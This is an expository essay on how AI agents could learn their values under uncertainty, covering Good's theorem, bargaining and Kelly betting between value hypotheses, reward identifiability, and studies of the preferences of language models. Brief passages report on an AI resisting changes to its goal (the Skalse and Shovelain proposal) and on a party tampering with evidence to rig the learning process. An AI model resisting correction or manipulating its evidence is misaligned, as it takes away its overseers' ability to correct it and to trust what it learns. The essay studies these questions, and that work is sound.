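The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about free evidence in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can choose among options Aⱼ now, or first see the result eₖ of a free test. The world is in one of several states Kᵢ, which here include the truth about the agent's values. Then

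$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(K_i \mid e_k)\,U(A_j, K_i) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_i P(K_i)\,U(A_j, K_i)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the test, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that waits can pick a different option for each result. It can also pick the option it would choose now whatever the result, which gives it the value on the right side, so waiting can't be worse. Waiting is better if some possible result would change the agent's choice.

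The engineers' design notes had a 40% chance of mentioning human welfare. If the 60/40 agent doesn't read them, it builds the factory, worth 0.6. If it reads them and finds a mention, its credence in flourishing rises to 70% and it builds the hospital, worth 0.7. If it finds none, its credence in paperclips rises to 80% and it builds the factory, worth 0.8. Reading first is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76.

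Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out what the proof assumes. The test must be free, and it must leave the world and the options as they were. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to update correctly and then choose the best option by its new credences. Ulysses doesn't expect this of himself, because he believes that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are harmless. The general condition is van Fraassen's reflection principle, written here for a possible set of future credences p*:

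$$P(q \mid P_{\text{new}} = p^*) = p^*(q)$$

Ulysses violates this condition, and an agent with a riggable learning process may violate it too.

Good's theorem also fails for agents that count their own choices as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. An experimenter who predicts people's choices fairly well has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms points out that if she offered a look inside the opaque box before the choice, an agent of this kind would presumably refuse. It knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and it regards taking both as evidence that the opaque box is empty. Causal decision theory avoids this problem, which gives the 60/40 agent another reason to treat its own choices as interventions.

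### Reflecting on what an option involves

Good's theorem is about learning which state the world is in. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for an agent that works out what one of its options involves. The agent takes an option A and splits it into two more specific versions by drawing a distinction it hadn't considered before. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give to the two versions, and let q be the probability that doing A would have meant doing the first one. The agent doesn't know any of these numbers yet, but its current valuation has to satisfy what they call the refinement reflection principle:

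$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1 + (1 - q)\,u_2\big]$$

Their theorem says that if A is the option the agent currently rates highest, and there is some chance that the two versions differ in value, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of the best option after refinement}\big] > U_0(A)$$

The proof is that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any weighted average that includes both. This is why the arborist gained from distinguishing the two ways of dividing the orange.

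The gain here is strictly positive, whereas Good's theorem allows it to be zero. This is partly because London and Mohseni assume that the agent can choose between the versions once it has told them apart. If a coin toss decided how to divide the orange, the arborist would gain nothing from knowing the difference.

The basic theorem also assumes that reflection is free. If each round instead reduces value by a fixed amount, and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as that loss. With gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and a loss of 0.03 per round, it should reflect twice, for a net gain of 0.09. If reflection were free and there were always another useful distinction to draw, the agent would never stop. Skyrms describes the same problem with free evidence, where an agent that always waits for more never acts.

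Parties to a bargain can also gain from this kind of reflection. London and Mohseni consider two parties who divide a resource equally and then discover that it has two parts, which they value differently. If each wants only one part, as with the orange's seeds and rind, each goes from getting half of what it wants to getting all of it. Their proof for the general case assumes that neither party to a Nash bargain can lose when more options become available and the disagreement point stays the same. This isn't true of all Nash bargains. Suppose each party's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, a compromise is worth 0.75 to both, and disagreement is worth 0. If someone adds an option worth 1 to the first party and 0.7 to the second, it becomes the Nash bargain because the product of its values, 1 × 0.7, is greater than 0.75 × 0.75. The second party then loses 0.05. The theorem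 may still hold for the bargains that London and Mohseni describe, but it needs a different proof.

An agent that hedges by bargaining can therefore have good reason to examine its options more closely. It may not have the same reason to learn which hypothesis is true, because the answer also changes how much each hypothesis gets from the bargain.

### A test that both parties refuse

Suppose the 60/40 agent can take a perfect test of its values that uses up a fraction c of its resources. If it maximises the mixture, with linear utilities on a common scale, then without the test it will make only paperclips, and its expected utility is 0.6. With the test, it can devote its remaining resources to the right hypothesis, for an expected utility of 1 − c. It therefore takes the test if c is below 0.4.

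Hedging doesn't by itself weaken the agent's incentive to learn which hypothesis is right. If utility is the square root of the share, the same kind of agent gives 69% of the universe to paperclips and has an expected utility of about 0.72. It would give up as much as 48% of its resources to run the test.

The result is different if the agent bargains and both parties share its credences. Without the test, the Nash solution divides the universe 60/40. After the test, the credences are 100% and 0%, so one party gets everything. A free test is therefore the same to the parties as the earlier lottery for the whole universe, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator.

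With linear utilities, the division and the lottery are worth the same to each party, so neither will give up resources to run the test. With square-root utilities, both refuse the test even when it uses no resources, because the division is worth more to each of them than the lottery (0.775 against 0.6 for the paperclip party, and 0.632 against 0.4 for the flourishing party). Both would rather destroy 39% of the universe and divide the rest 60/40 than run the test.

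This objection comes from a comment on Wei Dai's *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario* (2010), a post that compares bargaining with averaging. In the comment's example, a parliament has a button that randomly raises some members' vote shares and lowers others'. By conservation of expected evidence, no member can expect to gain votes by pressing it. The parliament might press it anyway because of some quirk in its rules, but it wouldn't spend vast resources on pressing it, even though working out what one values may be worth that much.

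In the same discussion, Toby Ord, who devised the parliamentary model with Bostrom, says that he and Bostrom would maximise expected value wherever the utilities are comparable. They see bargaining as a way to get the hard cases mostly right, not as a likely candidate for the one correct method. This limits the problem to the hard cases, but an agent with no common unit for paperclips and flourishing faces one of them.

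Another way to guarantee each hypothesis a share was to make the product x⁰·⁶(1 − x)⁰·⁴ the agent's utility function for final outcomes. This agent has no use for the test either, because the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are fixed in its utility function and it would divide the universe 60/40 whatever the test showed. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the evidence never changes the agent's choice.

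### Parties that expect to be proved right

Another fix from the discussion of Wei Dai's post is for each party to make its predictions on the assumption that its own hypothesis is true. The paperclip party is then certain that the test will favour paperclips. It expects 1 − c from the test and 0.6 from the division, so it votes for the test if c is below 0.4. The flourishing party votes for the test if c is below 0.6. Both therefore vote for it when c is below 0.4, which is also the limit for the agent that maximised the linear mixture.

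The parties' limit is the same for any utility that rises with the share of resources, because each party only compares two certain amounts. Unlike the mixture's limit, it also doesn't depend on a common unit. If we triple every number in the flourishing function, the agent that averages will give up at most a third of its resources instead of 40%.

One agent can coherently contain two parties that are each certain of winning, because the parties have to make their predictions in advance and a bad prediction counts against them. A participant in the discussion worried that this certainty means writing down the conclusion before seeing the evidence. It would if a party could claim to have been right whatever the result. The agent needs the parties' predictions anyway, as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. In the design notes example, the paperclip party gives a mention a probability of 20% and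 the flourishing party gives it 70%, and the weighted average of the two is the agent's own prediction of 40%.

A party also has good reason to consider only the worlds where it is right, because the mixture already works this way. An agent that averages gives no value to paperclips made in a world where it really values flourishing. In the original bargain, the parties shared beliefs and did value those paperclips, just as a person who wants paperclips still wants them after losing a vote. The mistake was to treat the parties like people with different tastes. A value hypothesis is a claim about what the agent values, so acting on it achieves nothing if the claim is false.

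The repair works only if the hypotheses predict different observations. If "I value human flourishing" is true of the agent, the design notes are more likely to mention welfare, because the people who wrote them also shaped the agent. It is much harder to say what anyone should expect to observe if utilitarianism is true. And if the agent's values are still forming, there may not yet be a truth for either party to assume.

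### Betting shares of the universe

Few tests are perfect, so the agent also needs a rule for changing the shares after weaker evidence. Parties that make different predictions can bet with each other. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyse markets where every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. They prove that the market price of a bet equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

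Suppose the parties bet on whether the notes mention welfare. Their shares match the agent's credences, so the price is 0.4, the agent's probability of a mention. The flourishing party thinks a mention is more likely than that, so under the Kelly rule it stakes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of its share. The paperclip party bets the other way and stakes (0.4 − 0.2)/0.4, also half. The flourishing party is risking 20% of the universe to win 30%, so its share rises from 40% to 70% if the notes mention welfare and falls to 20% if they don't.

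These are exactly the credences that Bayes' rule gave for the same evidence. In general, a party with share wᵢ that gave probability pᵢ to what happened ends up with

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

which is Bayes' rule with shares in place of credences. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* follows Garrabrant in deriving both Bayes' rule and Kelly betting from the idea of a geometrically rational agent.

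The agent will still learn even if the parties never change their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders, each with a fixed belief about how often an event would occur. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth among the traders matched the probabilities a Bayesian would have given to their beliefs.

Both parties are willing to bet. By its own predictions, the paperclip party expects an average share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, up from 0.60, and the flourishing party expects 0.55, up from 0.40. This solves the problem of the parliament's button without violating conservation of expected evidence, since the agent's own expectation of each share hasn't changed.

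Hedging and convergence can therefore coexist. A party never loses its whole share unless it gave zero probability to something that happened, but a party that keeps predicting better than its rival ends up with nearly everything. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. They measure errors by log loss, which charges a forecaster the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total loss is never more than ln(1/wᵢ) above that of trader i, where wᵢ is the trader's starting share. For the flourishing party, which starts with 40%, that is about 0.92, however many rounds there are. (Whether an agent will get enough good evidence about its values is a separate question.)

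### Why the size of the bets matters

The parties might not choose to bet like this. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a machine serving several people with different beliefs must do two things to be efficient. It must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine then observes. A contract that permanently fixes the weights at 0.55 and 0.45 is therefore inefficient once the parties make different predictions.

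Under Critch's rule, the weights follow Bayes' rule but the shares may not. Suppose the weights would lead to a 60/40 division if there were no evidence, and the agent then reads the design notes:

| Utility of a share | Flourishing's share after a mention | Flourishing's share after no mention |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 100% | 0% |
| **Square root** | 89% | 9% |
| **Logarithmic (Kelly)** | 70% | 20% |

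With linear utilities, each party is willing to stake everything, so a single ambiguous document can leave one of them with nothing. After a mention, the agent still gives paperclips a credence of 30%, but it has no resources left for them. The parties' shares stay in line with the credences only if the parties have logarithmic utilities or the designer imposes the Kelly rule on them.

A cautious designer could also limit the bets further, for example by having each party stake half of what the Kelly rule recommends. Flourishing would then get 55% after a mention and 30% otherwise. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated stakes of a fifth of the usual amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, but the market behaved as if old observations gradually lost weight, and its price was still fluctuating after 150 rounds.

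### Spending before the evidence arrives

The agent can match shares to its credences only while it still has resources to reassign. If 60% of the land is under factories that nobody can remove, a later credence of 99% in flourishing can change the use of at most the other 40%.

The agent could wait, but waiting would reduce its resources, just as the test did. Suppose the perfect test uses no resources but won't be available for ten years. If idle resources lose 3% of their value each year, they lose 26% over the ten years, and the agent that maximises the linear mixture will wait. If they lose 6% a year, the total loss is 46%, so the agent makes paperclips now and never uses the test.

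Sometimes the agent can save only part of what it has. Suppose it must use half of its land today or lose it, and can keep the other half until after a free test. It will then give the second half to whichever hypothesis is true:

| What the agent does with the first half | Land well used if paperclips is true | Land well used if flourishing is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All paperclips** | 100% | 50% | 80% |
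| **Divide it 60/40** | 80% | 70% | 76% |

The agent loses 4 percentage points on average by dividing the first half. If there were no test and it had to use all its land today, it would lose 8 by dividing it. The coming test also protects flourishing, because half of the land is still available if flourishing turns out to be right. This is a good reason for the preservation criterion to apply only to agents that expect no further evidence. But if the agent uses the first half for paperclips because it expects a test that never comes, it may have much less left to divide than it planned.

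### Losers who want their shares back

According to *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which develops Critch's result, contracts between people with different beliefs tend to implicitly settle bets between them. The paper suggests that making these bets explicit might help negotiations succeed, provided that the people involved still honour the contract once they know who has won.

A party that assumes its own hypothesis is true will always be tempted to back out when the evidence goes against it. If the notes mention welfare, the paperclip party regards this as bad luck, since it gave a mention only a 20% chance. It remains as certain of its hypothesis as before and would like to return to the 60/40 division, so the agent has to enforce the new shares.

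A party may also be able to interfere with the evidence, which would make the agent's learning process riggable. Suppose the design notes are in a building controlled by the paperclip party, which can read them first and remove any mention of welfare. If the agent trusts the altered notes, the paperclip party is sure to get 80% of the universe, compared with the 70% it would expect if the notes were left unaltered.

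If the agent knows that the party can do this, it should expect to find no mention in the notes whichever hypothesis is right, so it learns nothing from them and the shares stay at 60/40. The paperclip party then does worse than the 70% it expected from an honest reading, so it would have been better off without access to the notes. A designer could put the notes beyond the reach of both parties, but this becomes harder as the parties control more of the universe. If the less likely hypothesis is given real resources to preserve its value, the party that acts for it can also use them to tamper with later evidence.

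## Will evidence lead to firm and correct conclusions about values?

Even if nobody tampers with the evidence, the 60/40 agent might never become sure of its values, or might become sure of the wrong ones. The fourth criterion for a good model, that credences should converge, combines three claims: that credence will concentrate on a single hypothesis, that this hypothesis will be true, and that careful reflection can lead to only one conclusion. Any one of these can be true of an agent while another is false.

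### How fast can credence converge?

Suppose that flourishing, the 40% hypothesis, is true. The agent watches people choose between a clinic and a warehouse. If flourishing is true, they choose the clinic with probability 0.7 each time, and if paperclips is true, with probability 0.3. Each choice of the clinic therefore multiplies the odds on flourishing by 7/3, and each choice of the warehouse multiplies them by 3/7. On average, one choice raises the logarithm of the odds by

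$$0.7\ln\tfrac{7}{3} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.34$$

The agent starts with odds of 2 to 3, whose logarithm is −0.41. Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.60. The gap is 5.0, so the agent needs about 15 choices to reach odds of 99 to 1.

The figure of 0.34 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which measures how much worse the false hypothesis predicts, on average, than the true one. As it shrinks, learning slows down sharply:

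| Chance of the clinic if flourishing is true | Chance of the clinic if paperclips is true | Choices needed, on average, for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 62 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 1,560 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

Bad luck can mislead the agent. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, there is a 1.4% chance that it becomes 99% sure of paperclips before it becomes 99% sure of flourishing. It will almost certainly recover if it keeps watching, but not if it stops learning at 99%.

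The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If one person chooses the clinic and 14 others copy her, the agent has seen only one informative choice, and its credence in flourishing should rise to 61%.

### Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as in the last row of the table, the agent's odds on flourishing stay at 2 to 3 however much it observes. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, has had this problem from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this set always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

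Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave even when the supply of data is infinite. They treat a data source as a function f of the true reward function, and the intended use as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions,

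$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In other words, any two reward functions that the data can't separate must also lead to the same result in use.

Some ambiguity passes this test. Suppose a reward function adds 9 when the agent enters the kitchen and subtracts 10 when it leaves, and the agent values each step at 90% of the one before. If the agent leaves one step after entering, the penalty counts as 9 at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel out. If it stays longer, subtracting 1 for each extra step keeps the discounted total at zero. Behaviour can't reveal whether the true reward function includes these changes, but an agent that only wants to act optimally doesn't need to know.

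Other ambiguity is harmless only until the world changes. Suppose people can press a button that builds a factory or a hospital with equal probability. Under one hypothesis, the factory is worth 1 and the hospital 0, and under the other, these values are reversed. The button is worth 0.5 under both, so they make the same predictions about when people will press it. An agent that starts at 60/40 between the hypotheses is still at 60/40 after a million presses. If somebody then rewires the button so that it always builds a factory, the agent needs to know which hypothesis is right, but the presses it has seen can't help it tell.

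Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a data source reveals only the average reward of each action, the learnt reward function is essentially unconstrained for any action whose effects differ in the new environment. The same holds for any data that can be calculated from those averages, including the behaviour of a perfectly rational expert. The result assumes that reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does with the button.

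Better questions can remove some of the ambiguity. Asking people to compare a factory with a hospital would separate the two hypotheses immediately. Comparisons can even be more informative when people make mistakes. The person who preferred apples to pears and pears to plums revealed only a ranking. But suppose she errs more often when two options are close in value, according to the formula

$$P(\text{apple over pear}) = \frac{e^{5u(\text{apple})}}{e^{5u(\text{apple})} + e^{5u(\text{pear})}}$$

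If an apple is worth 1 and a pear 0.5, she picks the apple 92% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the pear is worth 0.9. The agent can therefore infer the difference in value from her error rate, provided that she does err in this way and the agent sees enough choices to estimate the rate.

Combining data sources also helps if each answers a question the others leave open. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources from a single environment leave similar questions open. They suggest gathering evidence in several environments, which for the agent would mean watching people use buttons with different odds.

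### Values or mistakes?

More environments won't solve the problem if the agent doesn't know how rational people are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

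Suppose an engineer always chooses a hospital over a factory. At least four explanations fit perfectly:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Human flourishing | She picks whatever she values most |
| Paperclips | She picks whatever she values least |
| Nothing | She picks hospitals whatever her values are |
| Doing exactly what she does | She picks whatever is rewarding right now |

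Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, because we can choose one that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour we saw.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific way of choosing between explanations, which is to prefer the simplest, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to produce the engineer's whole policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation in the third row is hardly any longer than the policy, since it adds only the instruction to ignore her values. A realistic explanation should be longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the length,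 so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite.

The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

They conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's values or rationality that it can't derive from observation. A small calculation shows how much these do. Suppose the 60/40 agent is 99% sure that the engineer picks what she values and gives 1% to the chance that she reliably picks the opposite. When she chooses the hospital, its credence in flourishing rises to

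$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.99}{0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.01} \approx 98.5\%$$

If it thought the two planners were equally likely, its credence would stay at 40%. In both cases, a thousand more hospitals would not change its credence, because each remaining explanation already predicts them.

The problem may be less serious in practice. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people judge one another to be irrational all the time, and often agree. When a man walks out into the rain and then runs back for his umbrella, his neighbours conclude that he made a mistake, not that he briefly wanted to get wet. People must share some normative assumptions, and a designer could try to write them down.

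### Certainty about the least bad hypothesis

The discussion so far has assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If none is, its credence may still converge. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, credence still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to much larger families of hypotheses, and showed that credence gathers around the candidates whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

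Suppose people actually choose the clinic 55% of the time, for reasons that have little to do with either hypothesis. Flourishing predicts 70% and paperclips predicts 30%, so both are wrong, but the divergence from the truth is 0.050 for flourishing and 0.135 for paperclips. The log odds on flourishing therefore rise by 0.085 per choice on average. After about 59 choices the agent is 99% sure of flourishing, although the evidence shows only that it predicts better than paperclips does.

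If people choose the clinic exactly half the time, the two hypotheses predict equally badly. Berk showed that the agent's credence may then never settle. The odds drift at random, and however long the agent watches, it will keep returning to being more than 99% sure of flourishing at some times and more than 99% sure of paperclips at others.

An agent can also go wrong when the right utility function is in its pool. Suppose people value flourishing, but the form they fill in has the warehouse already ticked, and 60% of them leave it that way. An agent that doesn't know about the ticked box still expects people who value flourishing to choose the clinic 70% of the time. After about 25 choices, it becomes 99% sure that people value paperclips. Its hypothesis about values was correct, but it combined that hypothesis with a false one about how people choose, and the evidence counted against the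 combination. This danger is realistic, since Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the models of rationality that learning algorithms assume.

Acting on a wrong model can create further instability. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that act, observe the consequences and update by Bayes' rule, and notes that the agents' actions sometimes fail to converge. Suppose people want a balance of factories and hospitals, which neither of the agent's hypotheses allows for. While the agent favours paperclips, it builds factories, so people start asking for hospitals. This raises its credence in flourishing until it builds hospitals, and then people start asking for factories, so the agent could keep switching forever.

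More data makes false certainty worse, because the agent grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. A "none of the above" hypothesis is one possible safeguard.

### What if no utility function is the right one?

Adding more utility functions to the pool would not avoid this if no utility function could be the right one for human values, as Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap*. The argument rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If some conflicts between values have no correct ranking, every utility function is wrong about those conflicts.

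Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Engineers could avoid fixing the weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all four values. But the system must still either remove a post or leave it up, and Spizzirri argues that this choice requires weighting the values after all, deciding arbitrarily, or having a person judge each case.

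The argument depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but contested, and it proves less than it may seem to. If two options are incommensurable, an agent that picks either one hasn't ranked them wrongly, because they have no ranking. An agent could hold hypotheses that rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked, and it could still learn from evidence that a clinic and a school are both better than a landfill site.

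Spizzirri also worries that a concept can split into two. Suppose people train a system to be transparent when that only means giving clear explanations. Later the system becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the old evidence doesn't favour either reading because nobody had needed to distinguish them. Spizzirri concludes that the danger comes from closing a specification to revision. On that view, an agent whose credences have fully converged has a problem, even if it converged on the best hypothesis available at the time.

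### Aiming at the limit of a sequence

Skalse and Shovelain, in *Updating Utility Functions*, propose a way to leave values open to revision while still giving the AI a definite goal. The designer specifies a process P that would produce a sequence of utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each meant to improve on the one before. The AI's goal is to maximise the limit of the sequence:

$$U_\infty = \lim_{i \to \infty} U_i$$

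In the example, P takes a proposed utility function and a set of notes, and gives them to a group of simulated human brains. The simulated people spend many subjective years discussing what humans value, with a copy of the internet to consult. They then produce a better proposal and notes for the next group. This process only defines U∞, so nobody has to run it, and the AI can use any method to estimate the limit.

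Suppose each Uᵢ is a mixture of paperclips and flourishing on a common scale, and the weight on flourishing rises from 0.4 to 0.55, 0.625, 0.6625 and so on, with each revision half the size of the last. The limit is 0.7. An AI that can work this out should use a weight of 0.7 from the start, although no proposal in the sequence reaches it.

Skalse and Shovelain expect such an AI to take actions that are good on most plausible values of U∞, to keep its options open, and to want to learn more. It wouldn't run unethical experiments to find out what people value, because U∞ would presumably assign low value to such experiments. It would also resist attempts to give it a different goal. If P is a fixed mathematical definition, nothing the AI does can change U∞, so its learning process is uninfluenceable.

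The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. The AI has to reason about the result of a calculation that it can't carry out, and ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that the results of all calculations are already known. The AI must therefore be very capable from the start. P's definition must also include all the information P needs. If understanding human values requires a fact about the brain that nobody has discovered, P can't supply it. Letting P request a survey would help, but the AI could then influence the answers, which brings back the problem of rigging.

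The designer also has to ensure that a limit exists. If the weight on flourishing alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, U∞ doesn't exist and the AI has no goal. Changing the scale can cause the same failure. The sequence U, 2U, 4U and so on represents the same preferences at every step, but it has no limit, so P must also keep the scale fixed.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the post, is that the AI can't infer anything about a sequence's limit from the first few terms unless it knows how much later terms can change. In the example, if the AI knows that each revision is at most half the size of the last, after the fourth proposal it can be sure the limit lies between 0.625 and 0.70. Without such a bound, the weight could end up anywhere, and the AI might be too uncertain to do anything useful. The commenter also argued that the hardest part of the problem is now hidden inside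 P. Skalse and Shovelain partly accept this, but think that defining P might be easier than inferring values from behaviour, since P doesn't have to be practical to run.

### Could reflection end in several places?

Even if P has a limit, a different process might have a different one. Some philosophers hold that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. They hope that most disagreements about values come from ignorance and confusion, so that any sensible process of reflection would lead to the same result.

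The hope that evidence will lead to firm and correct conclusions about values fits some cases well. Suppose a man spends his evenings caring for a robot dog because he thinks it has feelings. He would stop if he learnt that it had none, almost regardless of how he learnt it. He already wanted to help creatures that can feel, but he was wrong about which creatures those were.

Other cases involve no such mistake. A novel might contain no falsehoods or bad arguments but still turn most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist who reflects without reading it would stay an altruist, but if she read it, she would become an egoist and be glad she had read it. Whether the novel would enlighten or corrupt her depends on whether reading it belongs in an ideal process of reflection, and the two versions of her would disagree about that.

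There is no obvious neutral way to choose the process for idealising a person's values. We could require that the idealised person know everything, but a mind that could hold all that knowledge would be very different from the actual person's, and its values might depend on how we enlarged it. We could let the actual person choose the process now, but her present views may be confused, which is why we wanted to idealise them. We could let her idealised self choose, but different processes may produce different idealised selves, and we would first need to decide which of them to ask.

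Reflection can converge to different endpoints depending on where it starts. In a simple model, an agent finds arguments for its leading value more persuasive, so each round of reflection squares its odds. If it starts with 40% credence in flourishing, or odds of 2 to 3, its credence falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4%, and approaches zero. An agent that starts at 60% approaches 100% just as quickly. Both reach firm conclusions, and each might take its growing confidence as a sign that reflection is working. But each could have predicted the direction of every change, so by conservation of expected evidence neither was learning about a fixed fact.

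Reasonable processes might still mostly agree. They might all reject cruelty and differ only over obscure questions. But the convergence of one process isn't evidence that others would reach the same values, so a designer who picks P may also be picking some of the AI's values. The 60/40 agent could instead treat each process's endpoint as a value hypothesis and divide its resources among them, although it would then need a credence for each process.

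### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Experiments on language models can test the more modest claim that a model's choices fit a single utility function. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones.

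They then gave each outcome a utility in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these curves to some of the comparisons and tested them on others.

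For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the test comparisons, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were less likely to have circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

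These results show that a utility function describes the models' stated preferences well, but not that the models pursue those preferences. The method also removes some kinds of incoherence before measuring the rest. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't say that two outcomes are incomparable, so the experiment can't test Berlin's view. And if a model always picks whichever option comes first, asking in both orders makes it look indifferent instead of inconsistent.

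Coherent preferences needn't be permanent either. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. An agent that is unsure of its values might therefore learn from its consistent choices only what its latest training rewarded.

The utilities of larger models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learnt from overlapping training data. If so, their agreement is like that of the 14 people who copied the first one's choice of the clinic, and it gives little evidence that capable minds converge on the same values.

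### Do models fail in consistent ways?

Another line of work asks whether models that make mistakes make the same ones each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all scatter scores 1.

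They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learnt the right target sooner than they learnt to approach it reliably.

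In a February 2026 blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the link with longer tasks their most robust finding. They take it as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics doubt that the measurements support this conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is a ratio, so a model that is almost never wrong can score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. At the other extreme, a broken program that always prints the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that a small model's bias may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. A reply from the paper's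 side accepted some of these points and promised changes. It said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

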